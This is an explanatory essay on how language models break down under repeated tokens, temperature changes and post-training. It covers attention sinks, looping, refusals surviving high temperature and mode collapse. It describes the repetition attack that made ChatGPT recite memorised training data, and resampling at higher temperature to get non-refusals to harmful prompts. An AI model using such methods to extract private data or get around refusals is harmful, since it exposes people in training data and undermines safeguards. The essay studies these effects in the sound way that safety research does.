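In attention, each position gives a weight to itself and to every earlier position, and the weights must add up to one. Often none of these positions holds useful information, and models learn to put much of the weight on the first token of the text, even if that token means nothing. Researchers call a token that draws attention in this way an attention sink, and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes the pattern.

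According to *the curious case of the bos token*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the first token often receives more than half of the attention from later positions, and its internal values can be hundreds of times larger than those of other tokens. The "bos token" is a marker that software places at the beginning of a sequence. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) suggest that this attention sink gives the network a way to do nothing at a given step, so that it doesn't keep blending information from different tokens until they become hard to tell apart.

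For this to work, the network has to identify the first token. Yona and colleagues studied how LLaMA-2, another open model from Meta, does this. Many attention heads in its first layer (a head is one of several attention operations that run side by side) give little weight to the token they are computing for and more to any other. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the first token can attend only to itself. As a result, its vector leaves the first layer different from all the others, which marks it as the first token.

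One or two neurons slightly later in the network respond to the mark by adding very large values to the first token's vector, and later layers then attend heavily to that token. To find these "sink neurons", the team ranked neurons by how much each added to the first token's vector, then switched off the top candidates, which sharply reduced the large values.

When the text is "poem" repeated hundreds of times, a late copy has plenty of other tokens to attend to, but nearly all of them are identical to it. It therefore collects almost exactly what it would have collected from itself, and the first layer marks it as a first token. A comment under *the curious case of the bos token* compares the first layer to an employee who has to work out whether he is alone in a bar, and who gets it wrong when all the other customers look just like him. The sink neurons then respond, and the later layers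 attend heavily to a long row of tokens instead of to one.

Switching off the sink neurons shrank the values for both the repeated words and the true first token. This is good evidence that the same neurons are responsible for both.

### Why the prompt fades

Yona and colleagues also proved a theorem about texts that consist of k ordinary tokens, such as an instruction, followed by n copies of a token x. As n grows, the network's representation of the last copy converges to the representation it would give x with nothing before it.

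The core of the proof concerns a single layer. Let v be the vector that each copy of x passes on through attention, let v_1 to v_k be the vectors of the k earlier tokens, and let a_j be the weight that the last copy gives to earlier token j. The last copy collects

a_1 v_1 + ... + a_k v_k + (1 − a_1 − ... − a_k) v

A lone x can attend only to itself, so it collects v. Subtracting one from the other leaves

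a_1 (v_1 − v) + ... + a_k (v_k − v)

Each weight a_j is at most e^δ/n, where δ is a constant that depends on how widely the network's attention scores can vary. If no vector is longer than r, the difference is at most 2rk·e^δ/n, which goes to zero as n grows. Later layers can magnify the difference only by a limited factor, so it still goes to zero however many layers the network has.

As a rough example, suppose the instruction has 20 tokens and the last copy of the repeated word spreads its attention evenly. The instruction gets 29% of the attention after 50 copies, but only 2% after 1,000. If each instruction token got ten times as much attention as a copy of the word, the instruction's share would be 17% after 1,000 copies and would fall to 2% after 10,000.

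The proof needs all copies of the word to pass on the same vector v. This holds in most current models because they use a token's position only to decide how much attention to give it, not in the content that attention passes on. GPT-2 instead adds the position to the token's own vector. *The curious case of the bos token* did not observe the effect in the small version of GPT-2, but did not specifically look for it.

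The theorem may also explain why ChatGPT diverged only on single-token words. A late copy of a two-token word collects a mixture of two different vectors, which matches neither token alone. But then Breitenbach and Wood's two-token phrases shouldn't have worked, so either this explanation is incomplete or those phrases disrupted the models in some other way.

A theorem about infinitely many repetitions doesn't show that a few hundred are enough, so the team measured the effect. In LLaMA-2, 500 copies of a word brought the output of the first attention layer visibly close to its output for the word alone. The number of repeats needed to create a false sink varied a good deal between models:

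| Model | Type | Repeats needed | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | Base | 450 | 1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Base | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 1,200 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 4,000 | 2 |

The two base models needed the fewest repeats, which gives no reason to think that repetition works by disrupting something post-training added. It doesn't show that post-training protects a model either, because the models also differ in age and design.

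### The patch, and what it leaves unexplained

If the diagnosis is right, keeping the sink neurons inactive after the first token should stop the divergence. Yona and colleagues recorded a sink neuron's output at the second token, where it is normally inactive, and held it at that value for all later positions. This left the first token's sink intact. In their example, the patched LLaMA-1 kept writing "company" as requested, whereas the unpatched model had diverged.

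They then ran three patched models on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Score changes ranged from a loss of 1.83 percentage points to a gain of 0.97. The team calls this negligible, which seems fair for the two LLaMA models, where gains and losses mostly cancel out. Mistral lost about 0.5 to 1.1 points on every test, so the patch may slightly hurt its performance.

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between odd activations and odd text, because the researchers changed one small thing and the behaviour stopped. But they only showed examples of the repair and didn't measure how often it works. They confirmed the sink neurons in four models, but the details of the marking step only in LLaMA-2. Some words, such as "dust", never formed a sink in LLaMA-2, and the researchers don't know why. They also found that the fault can be triggered without repetition.

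Other research suggests that an extra sink doesn't always break generation. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, which covers 11 model families, describes weaker sinks that form in the middle layers at tokens other than the first. Perhaps generation fails only when sinks are too numerous or too strong. Some effects of repetition may also not come from this circuit. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) studies how repetitive prompts affect a model's ability to retrieve information and finds something similar to attention sinks, but it doesn't claim that the mechanism is the same.

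Nobody outside OpenAI could examine gpt-3.5-turbo in this way, so it is only a guess that its divergence had the same cause, though a reasonable one given how many other models share the fault.

The larger unexplained point is still why false sinks should lead to memorised text. Yona and colleagues give some examples of leaks from open models, but the main one is weak. After 50 repeats of a short word, Pythia 12B wrote a few sentences about 3D printing that resemble a web page in its training data. But the wording is different, and explanations of 3D printing tend to be similar anyway.

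Nasr and colleagues had suggested a partial explanation, that long repetition might have the same effect as the marker between pretraining documents. Developers usually join many documents together for pretraining and put this marker between them, so the network learns to ignore whatever came before it. After long repetition, the network might likewise write as if it were starting a new document. In LLaMA 7B, the team compared an internal vector at the repeated words with the one at the marker that starts a text, and found that the two became more alike as the repetition continued.

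This fits well with the theorem and would explain why "poem" led to poems, since a page containing only the word "poem" is probably a page of poetry. But it doesn't explain why ChatGPT recited old text instead of writing new text, or why other models in the same state hardly recited at all.

Nasr and colleagues speculated that ChatGPT was trained on its pretraining data many times over, and they showed that models trained this way output a larger share of that data. That can't be the whole explanation either. LLaMA 65B evidently holds plenty of memorised text, since under ordinary prompting it produced copied tokens almost as often as the instruct version of GPT-3.5 (0.79% against 0.85%), but it almost never reproduced any after diverging.

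### Which model comes back?

The uncovering view is right on one important point, that post-training had made the memorised text hard to reach but had not deleted it. Nasr and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 without using repetition, by training chat models a little further to complete text instead of holding a conversation. The share of copied tokens rose from 0.08% to 16.9% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.6% to 11.4% for GPT-4, the model on which their repetition attack had failed.

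But the claim that the base model comes back is much stronger than that. Base models also diverge, even though they have no persona to lose. LLaMA-1, for example, repeated "poem" for a page and then switched to a bland passage about American industry in the nineteenth century.

After 500 copies of "poem", the obvious prediction for a base model is another "poem". Base models usually continue repetitions readily, and even fall into loops on their own. So a chat model that stops repeating has failed at the base model's task as well as the Assistant's, since a healthy base model would have kept going.

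The recitation rates also don't look like a return to normal base-model behaviour. If repetition simply restored the base model, a diverged chat model should recite about as much as a base model does. But ChatGPT recited over three times as much as the instruct model, the closest available model to its base model, and the open base models recited almost nothing after they diverged. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts differed and OpenAI never released ChatGPT's actual base model.

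The Assistant could disappear in a simpler way, without anything escaping, though this is an inference from the theorem and not something Yona and colleagues tested. In the repetition experiment, nearly all the cues for playing the Assistant, such as the system message and the turn markers, come before the repeated word. If the influence of everything before the repetition fades, these cues fade along with the instruction to repeat. The network would then stop writing as the Assistant for the same reason it stopped writing "poem".

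An experiment by Breitenbach and Wood fits this idea. They put a long run of one word between two questions, and GPT-3.5 responded only to the second. It was still malfunctioning, because it then repeated its answer until it reached its length limit, but the text after the repetition had still influenced its output. A more direct test would be to put a new turn marker after the repetition and see whether the Assistant returns.

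Even if the cues fade completely, the model still has its post-trained weights, and the coin-flip test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a post-trained model differs from its base model even outside the Assistant's turn.

These weights also hold memorised text from post-training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025, later at ICML 2026), Barbero, Gu and colleagues studied open models whose developers had published their post-training data. They prompted the models with chat formatting that contained no message and let them write. Base models never see this formatting in ordinary pretraining, so the team expected it to bring up material from post-training, and it did.

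OLMo 2 13B's output was often very close to its supervised fine-tuning examples, but ordinary string matching missed nearly all of these cases. In one, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked solution but changed some of the wrong answers in a multiple-choice list. String matching scored the two texts at 0.70, well below the usual 0.9 threshold for near-copies. The team therefore used a second model to compare texts by meaning, and estimated that string matching undercounts leaked training examples at least tenfold.

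Their measure is looser than the 50-token rule, so it must sometimes count questions that the model composed itself in a familiar style. But they also found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. This is odd, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train a model to write the questions. For some questions, the probability that the model would produce them rose from about 10^−11 before this training to about 10^−5 after it.

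Barbero and colleagues didn't use repetition, so their results don't show what ChatGPT was reciting in 2023. The instruct model's 75% success rate is still good evidence that the longest passages came from pretraining. But their results undermine the general inference that a model reciting text has returned to being a base model, since a model can recite what it learned at any stage of training.

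The ChatGPT experiment couldn't have settled the question anyway, because the nine terabytes contained only pretraining text. If ChatGPT had recited one of OpenAI's private fine-tuning examples, the search would have found no match, and the passage would have been grouped with the nonsense and the text ChatGPT composed itself.

The same limitation affects any search for a hidden character in these results. The inventory includes poems, licences and email signatures but no complaints from a trapped mind. However, the team listed only text they could match to existing web pages, so they would not have counted a new complaint. Finding out whether diverged models tend to produce such complaints would require reading a random sample of all their output and comparing it with what base models write in the same state.

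Under ordinary prompting, gpt-3.5-turbo hardly recited training data at all. The 3% rate came from the same weights under endless repetition, a condition that hardly any user would create by accident. It shows that there is data for an attacker to steal, so people whose email addresses were in the training data have reason to worry. But it is a poor guide to what the model does when somebody asks for help with a letter.

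## Does temperature reveal behaviour or create it?

Long repetition disrupts the network's own computation. Temperature is applied only after that computation, when the software draws a token from the logits, so its effects should be easier to interpret. Models tend to repeat the same passage at temperatures near zero, and they write nonsense at temperatures well above one. Farid notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, advise users to stay between 0.5 and 0.7 to avoid both failures.

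Holtzman, Buys and colleagues made both problems widely known in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), when GPT-2 was new. Repetition became rarer as models grew and developers improved the training data. It returned with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, often restating facts or going back a step.

### Which models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. They sampled 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. An answer counted as looping if it contained the same run of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times. The table gives the share of looping answers at temperature zero.

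| Model | Answers that looped |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Looping fell in all nine models as the temperature rose. Within a family, the larger models looped less.

The last three rows are the most informative. The two OpenThinker3 models were distilled from QwQ-32B, which means that their developers trained them on text written by that stronger model. If they had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities perfectly, they would loop about as often as it does, in 4% of answers. The smaller one looped in 30%. Pipis and colleagues conclude that the loops come largely from errors in learning, meaning differences between the probabilities in the training text and those the model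 learned.

Hard problems also caused more looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. The Phi-4 models were the exception. They looped more on the problems they could solve, because they often solved the problem and then got stuck repeating that they would now present the answer.

### How a learning error becomes a loop

Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. With greedy decoding, the teacher always takes the correct step. Suppose also that the student can't tell the correct step from four wrong ones that look similar. The best it can do in training is divide the 70% evenly among all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is easy to learn and keeps its 30%, so it becomes the most likely option. Greedy decoding then makes the student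 restate the fact, which brings it back to much the same point, so it restates the fact again.

In general, if the easy option has probability p and the student can't distinguish the right option from the others in a group of n, the right option gets probability (1 − p)/n. Once that falls below p, the easy option is the most likely. Nothing in the training text favours looping here. The student loops because it has learned only the easy part of the text, not because it has learned to prefer looping in any interesting sense.

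Pipis and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on a maze to check that this happens in practice. At a junction, the path splits into five branches, one of which leads to the goal. The training examples sometimes jump back to the start. With greedy decoding, the network mostly shuttled between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5% of mazes, whereas picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%.

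A second maze experiment produced loops from much smaller errors. The training examples took the five branches equally often, so the network should have given each a probability of 20%. Its probabilities were slightly off, and the errors persisted from one visit to the junction to the next. The same branch ranked first on 80% of consecutive visits, so greedy decoding kept taking the same dead end. The second-ranked branch also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked option, so the network can't simply have been imitating its own earlier choices.

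Sampling at a positive temperature fixed this second kind of loop almost completely. The network solved 44% of the mazes with greedy decoding and about 99% at every positive temperature tested. Temperature helped much less with the first kind. When the training examples also explored wrong branches, the network at T = 1 still took routes nearly three times as long as a perfect learner's, because it gave the right branch too low a probability.

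Real models show something similar. On one AIME problem, about sorting pairs of letters, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck restating that each pair is in alphabetical order. The team cut its answer off where the final loop began and had both this student model and its teacher continue from there. With greedy decoding, all five of the student's attempts looped and none of the teacher's did. The team then drew 50 continuations from each model at T = 0.7 and used GPT-5 to check whether each contained a useful insight. One of the student's did, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At T = 1 the student's count rose to eight.

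In this single problem, the student already gave the useful continuations some probability. A higher temperature brought them up more often, but it didn't make the student match the teacher.

### Getting out of a loop

Once a model is in a loop, the sampling formula determines how long it stays there. Suppose that at each step, the token that continues the loop has a logit Δ higher than its only plausible alternative. At temperature T, the alternative is exp(−Δ/T) times as likely as the loop token, so the model leaves the loop about once every exp(Δ/T) steps. With a gap of 5, that is roughly 150 steps at T = 1 and 22,000 at T = 0.5, because halving the temperature squares the waiting time. Farid points out that the same law describes how heat lets a particle escape from a well, with the logit gap corresponding to the height of the wall.

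However, the gap can grow as a loop repeats. Farid ran GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, two small and old base models, with greedy decoding from 40 prompts each, and 37 of each model's 40 runs ended in a loop. The repeated passage was typically a little over 20 tokens long. In GPT-2, the median of the smallest gap in each cycle rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At T = 0.5, a lone competing token has about a one in three chance of being sampled when the gap is 0.36, but only about one in 1,400 when it is 3.63, so a model that doesn't leave a loop early will probably stay in it for a long time.

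Pipis and colleagues produced this effect by mixing looping examples into the maze training at a rate of only one in a thousand. The network was no more likely to start a loop, but once it was in one, its probability of continuing rose towards certainty. Ordinary training data also contains some long repetitions, such as those in song lyrics or badly made web pages. A text that has repeated itself 20 times will probably do so again, so continuing the loop is a good prediction.

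This is consistent with the ChatGPT experiment, in which hundreds of copies of "poem" made the model stop repeating the word. The fault behind that kind of divergence depends on nearly all the tokens being identical, so a passage of 20 different tokens needn't trigger it.

In Farid's models the gap levelled off, typically at around 4, so sampling would eventually escape any loop. The longer the model keeps writing, the lower the temperature it needs to escape. GPT-2 needed a temperature of about 0.67 for an even chance of escaping within one cycle, but only 0.40 for the same chance within 1,024 cycles.

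Larger models were harder to get out of a loop. Across four Pythia models with between 70 million and one billion parameters, the final gap rose from 3.0 to 4.8. Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, but both findings can be true because they measure different things. Pipis and colleagues counted how many answers contained a loop, while Farid measured how deep a loop becomes once it exists. A model could rarely fall into loops but be slow to leave them. Farid's largest model is also smaller than the smallest that Pipis and colleagues tested.

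Farid also tried raising the temperature automatically whenever GPT-2 began to loop. At a starting temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of texts ending in an exact loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. Raising the temperature affects only how later tokens are chosen, so the repeated passages stayed in the context and the network went on producing text that resembled them.

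A temperature high enough to prevent loops from the start is close to one that makes text incoherent. Farid counted a text as repetitive if it reused four-word phrases (4-grams) more than nearly all human text does, and as incoherent if it was less predictable to another model than 90% of human text. With GPT-2, the share of texts that passed both tests peaked at 82% at T = 0.8 and was below 25% at both 0.6 and 0.9. This range is very narrow, though it was wider for larger models, and the tests don't measure whether a text makes sense.

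A small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, also did best at a middle temperature. It reached the answer to 11 of 18 school mathematics problems at T = 0.6, compared with 5 at T = 0.2 and 4 at T = 1. At T = 0.2, it kept rephrasing the same step until it ran out of tokens on 13 of the 18 problems, but it never looped word for word.

### Refusals at high temperature

Gibberish is no use for studying dispositions, so the more interesting high-temperature outputs are those that still make sense. Refusals are a good example, because developers train models to decline certain requests and a reader can usually tell whether a model has declined.

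Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, gave seven open models 2,650 prompts from three public safety tests. A model should refuse about half of these prompts and answer the rest. The team first recorded each model's greedy reply, then drew ten replies at each of three temperatures. A panel of three other models voted on whether each reply was a refusal.

At T = 2, an average of 91.9% of replies to prompts that a model had refused were still refusals. The other 8.1% included both compliant and incoherent replies. This is a small drop for such a high temperature, but it looks larger when someone can try repeatedly. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten replies.

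The figures for T = 1, a perfectly ordinary temperature, are just as important:

| Model | At least one non-refusal in ten, T = 1 | The same, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 16% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 7% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 11% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11% | 21% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 17% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 25% |

For up to a sixth of the refused prompts, the model already answered occasionally at T = 1, which a single greedy reply would not have shown.

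A model with only two options, refusing and answering, shows why answers become more likely as temperature rises. Suppose refusing has a logit 4 higher than answering. At T = 1, the probability of an answer is 1/(1 + e^4), or 1.8%, and the chance of at least one answer in ten tries is 17%. At T = 2, the margin shrinks to 2, and those probabilities rise to 12% and 72%. At T = 0.7, they are only 0.3% and 3%. When a model favours refusal this strongly, tests run at any temperature between 0 and 0.7 should give almost the same refusal rate.

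The real models changed less than this between T = 1 and T = 2. One likely reason is that the prompts' margins vary widely. With a margin of 1, at least one non-refusal in ten tries is almost certain at both temperatures. With a margin of 10, it is very unlikely at T = 1 and has only a 6% chance at T = 2. Only prompts with margins in between change much. A real reply also has many tokens, so a model can start without refusing and still refuse later.

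Some of the non-refusals are not a loss, because models also refuse harmless requests and Howard and colleagues counted every refusal under greedy decoding as one to preserve. In one of the three tests, Gemma-4-E4B answered 71% of the harmless requests with greedy decoding and 77% at T = 2.

The results also may not carry over to models that think before they answer, because all the models with a reasoning mode ran with it switched off. The models also used sampling rules such as top-k and top-p, which exclude unlikely tokens, so this was not plain sampling at T = 2. With its default rule, Llama-3.1-8B produced degenerate text 99.97% of the time at T = 2, so the team switched it to a different rule, and about 92% of its refusals then survived.

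### The same logits at every temperature

Since the logits for a given context don't depend on the temperature, anyone with access to them can take a text sampled at T = 2 and calculate how probable it would have been at T = 1, by working out each token's probability at T = 1 and multiplying them together. The answer is never exactly zero under plain sampling. (A rule like top-p can make it zero, because it may exclude a token at T = 1 that it allows at T = 2.)

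In this sense a high temperature creates nothing, since everything it produces was already possible, but some of those outputs were extremely unlikely. For example, a strange reply might depart from the expected wording at five points, each time choosing an option 4 logits behind the most likely one. If those five choices are the only uncertain ones, the reply has a probability of about 1 in 42,000 at T = 2 and 1 in 530 million at T = 1. At T = 1, a service with a billion identical conversations would produce it about twice.

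Raising the temperature can help researchers find rare behaviours faster, but it makes some of them much more common than others. Suppose two replies each have a probability of one in a thousand at T = 1. The first depends on one very unlikely token, after which the rest follows. The second depends on seven mildly unlikely choices in a row. If each choice is between two options, the first reply becomes 31 times as common at T = 2 and the second only three times as common. A researcher who judged which behaviours matter by how often they appear at T = 2 would rank the first far ahead, although users at T = 1 would meet both equally often.

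The calculation also has to go token by token, because each draw changes the context for the next one. Howard and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-7B used greedy decoding, 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful requests from one test began with "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, 43% of samples had left the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of these no longer began like a recognisable refusal. The rest still did, but in different words. In that group, an internal feature associated with refusing was active at only 26% of the first few positions, compared with 56% in the samples that kept the greedy opening.

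Temperature affected that feature only indirectly. Sampling produced a less likely word, the network processed it as part of its own reply, and the feature's activity changed in response. Any later text is the network's real response to its context, but the model would rarely have reached that context at T = 1.

Researchers can therefore split the question in the section's title into two parts and measure each separately. First, they can calculate how likely the model is to reach a given half-finished reply at its normal temperature. Then they can give the model that reply and sample the rest at T = 1. If the text immediately returns to normal, the strangeness depended on constant noise. If it stays strange, the model has a tendency to continue that way, though perhaps it rarely reaches a point where that tendency shows.

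Changing the prompt, unlike changing the temperature, changes the logits themselves. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, each reworded in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings and translation into other languages. Rewording could clearly affect whether a model refused. A model that refuses a request in English but fulfils it in Tamil has a different probability of refusing in each language, and no temperature setting explains that difference.

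### What the three views can take from this

The malfunction view is right about gibberish at high temperature. Llama-3.1-8B is an almost perfect example, because the same weights produced nearly pure nonsense under one sampling rule and mostly coherent refusals under another.

Loops at low temperature are harder to explain on this view. Greedy decoding adds no noise, and the computation runs as usual. The output reflects probabilities the model learned in training, so if looping is a malfunction, it arose during training.

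Those errors also affect ordinary use. At temperatures where looping had largely disappeared, the OpenThinker3 students still wrote longer answers than their teacher, and in general the larger models wrote shorter ones. So a model's behaviour in the breakdown does seem to be related to how much it rambles before reaching an answer at normal settings, which users would notice. The evidence covers only a few model families, and size could explain much of it, since small models are worse at most things. Still, it links a breakdown to everyday behaviour better than any evidence from endless repetition. The disposition is an unremarkable tendency to repeat earlier steps when the next one is hard.

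People who think temperature reveals behaviour are right that a refusal under greedy decoding hides some chance of answering. But most of the evidence they need is visible at T = 1 if you sample ten times instead of once. Raising the temperature doesn't remove post-training, so both the refusal and the small chance of answering come from the post-trained weights. These experiments didn't compare either with a base model's behaviour.

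The evidence here doesn't support the more ambitious version of the view that temperature reveals behaviour, in which the Assistant hides an agent with its own aims. If high temperature exposed such an agent, we would expect harmful replies even to prompts the model had been answering harmlessly. Howard and colleagues tested prompts of this kind and found that between 0.7% and 1.4% of the replies at T = 2 were harmful. A defender of the view could reply that a hidden agent would have no reason to misbehave when someone asks for a recipe. That may be so, but then high temperature is a poor way to look for one.

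On the many-characters view, random draws are a rough test of how close other characters are, because noise doesn't push towards any particular one. On harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B had refused with greedy decoding, 93% of its replies at T = 2 were still refusals. Only 47% of the replies used one of the standard openings, down from 73% at T = 1, so the Assistant's wording changed far more than its decision. In all seven models, a simple classifier could also predict the greedy decision almost perfectly from the network's activity at the end of the prompt, before the software had drawn any tokens.

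About 6% of Qwen2.5-7B's samples on those requests were coherent non-refusals at T = 2, compared with 4% at T = 1. Some could come from a different character introduced by a chance word, and others from the same Assistant giving a cautious or partial answer to a borderline request. A vote on whether a reply is a refusal can't distinguish between the two. That would require measuring the character itself.

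## Is the narrow range of outputs trained in or uncovered?

If you ask a chat model for a metaphor about time, at an ordinary temperature and with nothing else in the context, it will probably compare time to a river. This is mode collapse, and since it happens under normal conditions, the model's preference for this metaphor has to come from probabilities it learned in training.

People disagree about which part of training causes the narrow range of outputs. Some think post-training creates it as a side effect of teaching the model to please people. Others think the base model already favoured certain outputs and post-training only brought those preferences out. This second explanation is a kind of uncovering view, but it reverses the usual roles because post-training does the uncovering.

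### A wrong guess about the cause

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described a narrow range of outputs in text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further. The original title ended with "due to RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training). After several sources said that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on this model, the author added a correction asking readers to substitute "mystery method" for "RLHF" throughout the post.

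OpenAI had in fact fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on samples people had rated highly. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in that model than in models trained with RLHF. Some RLHF models had higher entropy than base models, meaning their probabilities were more evenly spread. These experiments were early, but they are a good reason not to blame narrow outputs on RLHF just because it is the best-known part of post-training.

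### How narrow are the answers?

The best-known measurement comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They selected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations to make a dataset called Infinity-Chat. For 100 of these requests, they drew 50 answers from each of more than 70 models at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector, then compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. One model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers paired at random from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

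Different models' outputs also resembled each other, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues don't determine the cause, but the possibilities they list include pretraining data, alignment and contamination with machine-written text.

Random pairs mostly answer different requests, so the gap between 0.8 and 0.1 makes the collapse look more extreme than it is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline of paired answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed 0.8 only two to three times as often. Some convergence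 remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* now says the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. It was a river in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had collected. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer's team tried. People might converge on a river too, since the comparison goes back to Heraclitus. Schaeffer's team ran a small pilot to collect human answers for comparison, but discarded it because they suspected that a language model had written most of the answers.

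Nobody has a good figure for how much less varied models' answers to these requests are than people's. The dispute about causes doesn't require one, because it depends on how a chat model compares with its own base model.

### Why preference training would narrow a model

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the narrow range of outputs to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters slightly favor familiar text, even a model that learns perfectly from their ratings will produce a narrower range of outputs.

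The argument needs a measure of familiarity, and the team uses the probability that a base model gives to an answer. Let p(y) be that probability for answer y. The reward is then

r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

where u(y) is how good the answer really is and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Preference training usually looks for a new distribution q that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the model it started with. It does this by subtracting a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p. A standard result gives the best q:

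q(y) is proportional to p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Putting the first formula into the second turns the familiarity term into another power of p(y):

q(y) is proportional to p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(y)/β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving the base model's probabilities raised to a power greater than one.

Suppose a base model gives three equally good jokes about coffee probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, which makes the power 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their total of 0.160 gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. At a power of 10, the most likely joke would have a probability of 0.99. Cubing has the same effect as a temperature of one third would if it could be applied to whole answers instead of single tokens.

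To test whether raters behave this way, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from a public set of ratings. Raters still tended to call the more probable answer more helpful, and the estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula, because the team measured log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, which may explain some of the apparent preference for familiar text. I think the direction of the effect is believable and its size is unknown.

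The same team restored much of the variety by changing the prompt to ask for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Most of the range therefore remains in the weights after post-training.

This account is usually cited, correctly, as evidence that training causes mode collapse. But the formula never changes how equally good answers rank by probability. The joke that ends up at 78% already ranked first in the base model, at 50%, so on this account post-training concentrates probability on the answer that pretraining made most likely.

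The penalised objective can narrow a model's outputs even if raters don't prefer familiar answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes lost diversity as the natural result of optimising this objective correctly. The second formula shows why. When two answers have equal rewards, training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, so a correct solution that starts out a hundred times rarer than another stays that much rarer. When the rewards differ slightly, a small β magnifies the difference. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7 at β = 0.05 and by 22,000 at β = 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues list a weak penalty and equal rewards among the common settings in which the optimum concentrates on a narrow set of answers. Their remedy is to rescale the rewards so that the optimum covers every good answer.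 *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar argument about simply maximising the average reward.

### Where the variety goes

These arguments concern where training would end up if it ran to completion. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines what happens in practice by following OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through its training. The institute published intermediate versions of three lines that start from the same 7B base model. Think learns to reason before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero applies only reinforcement learning to the base model. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

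| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

RL-Zero's 93% counts somewhat against the claim that reinforcement learning collapses by design, although its training may have stopped well short of the optimum. It also kept all of the base model's variety on a story-writing task, but it had received no reward for good stories.

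The Instruct line is more informative because its supervised fine-tuning starts from the Think model, which was already narrow and had learned from the reasoning of just two teacher models. The Instruct data came from a wider range of sources, and training on it restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. So more fine-tuning can make a model's outputs more varied if the data are varied.

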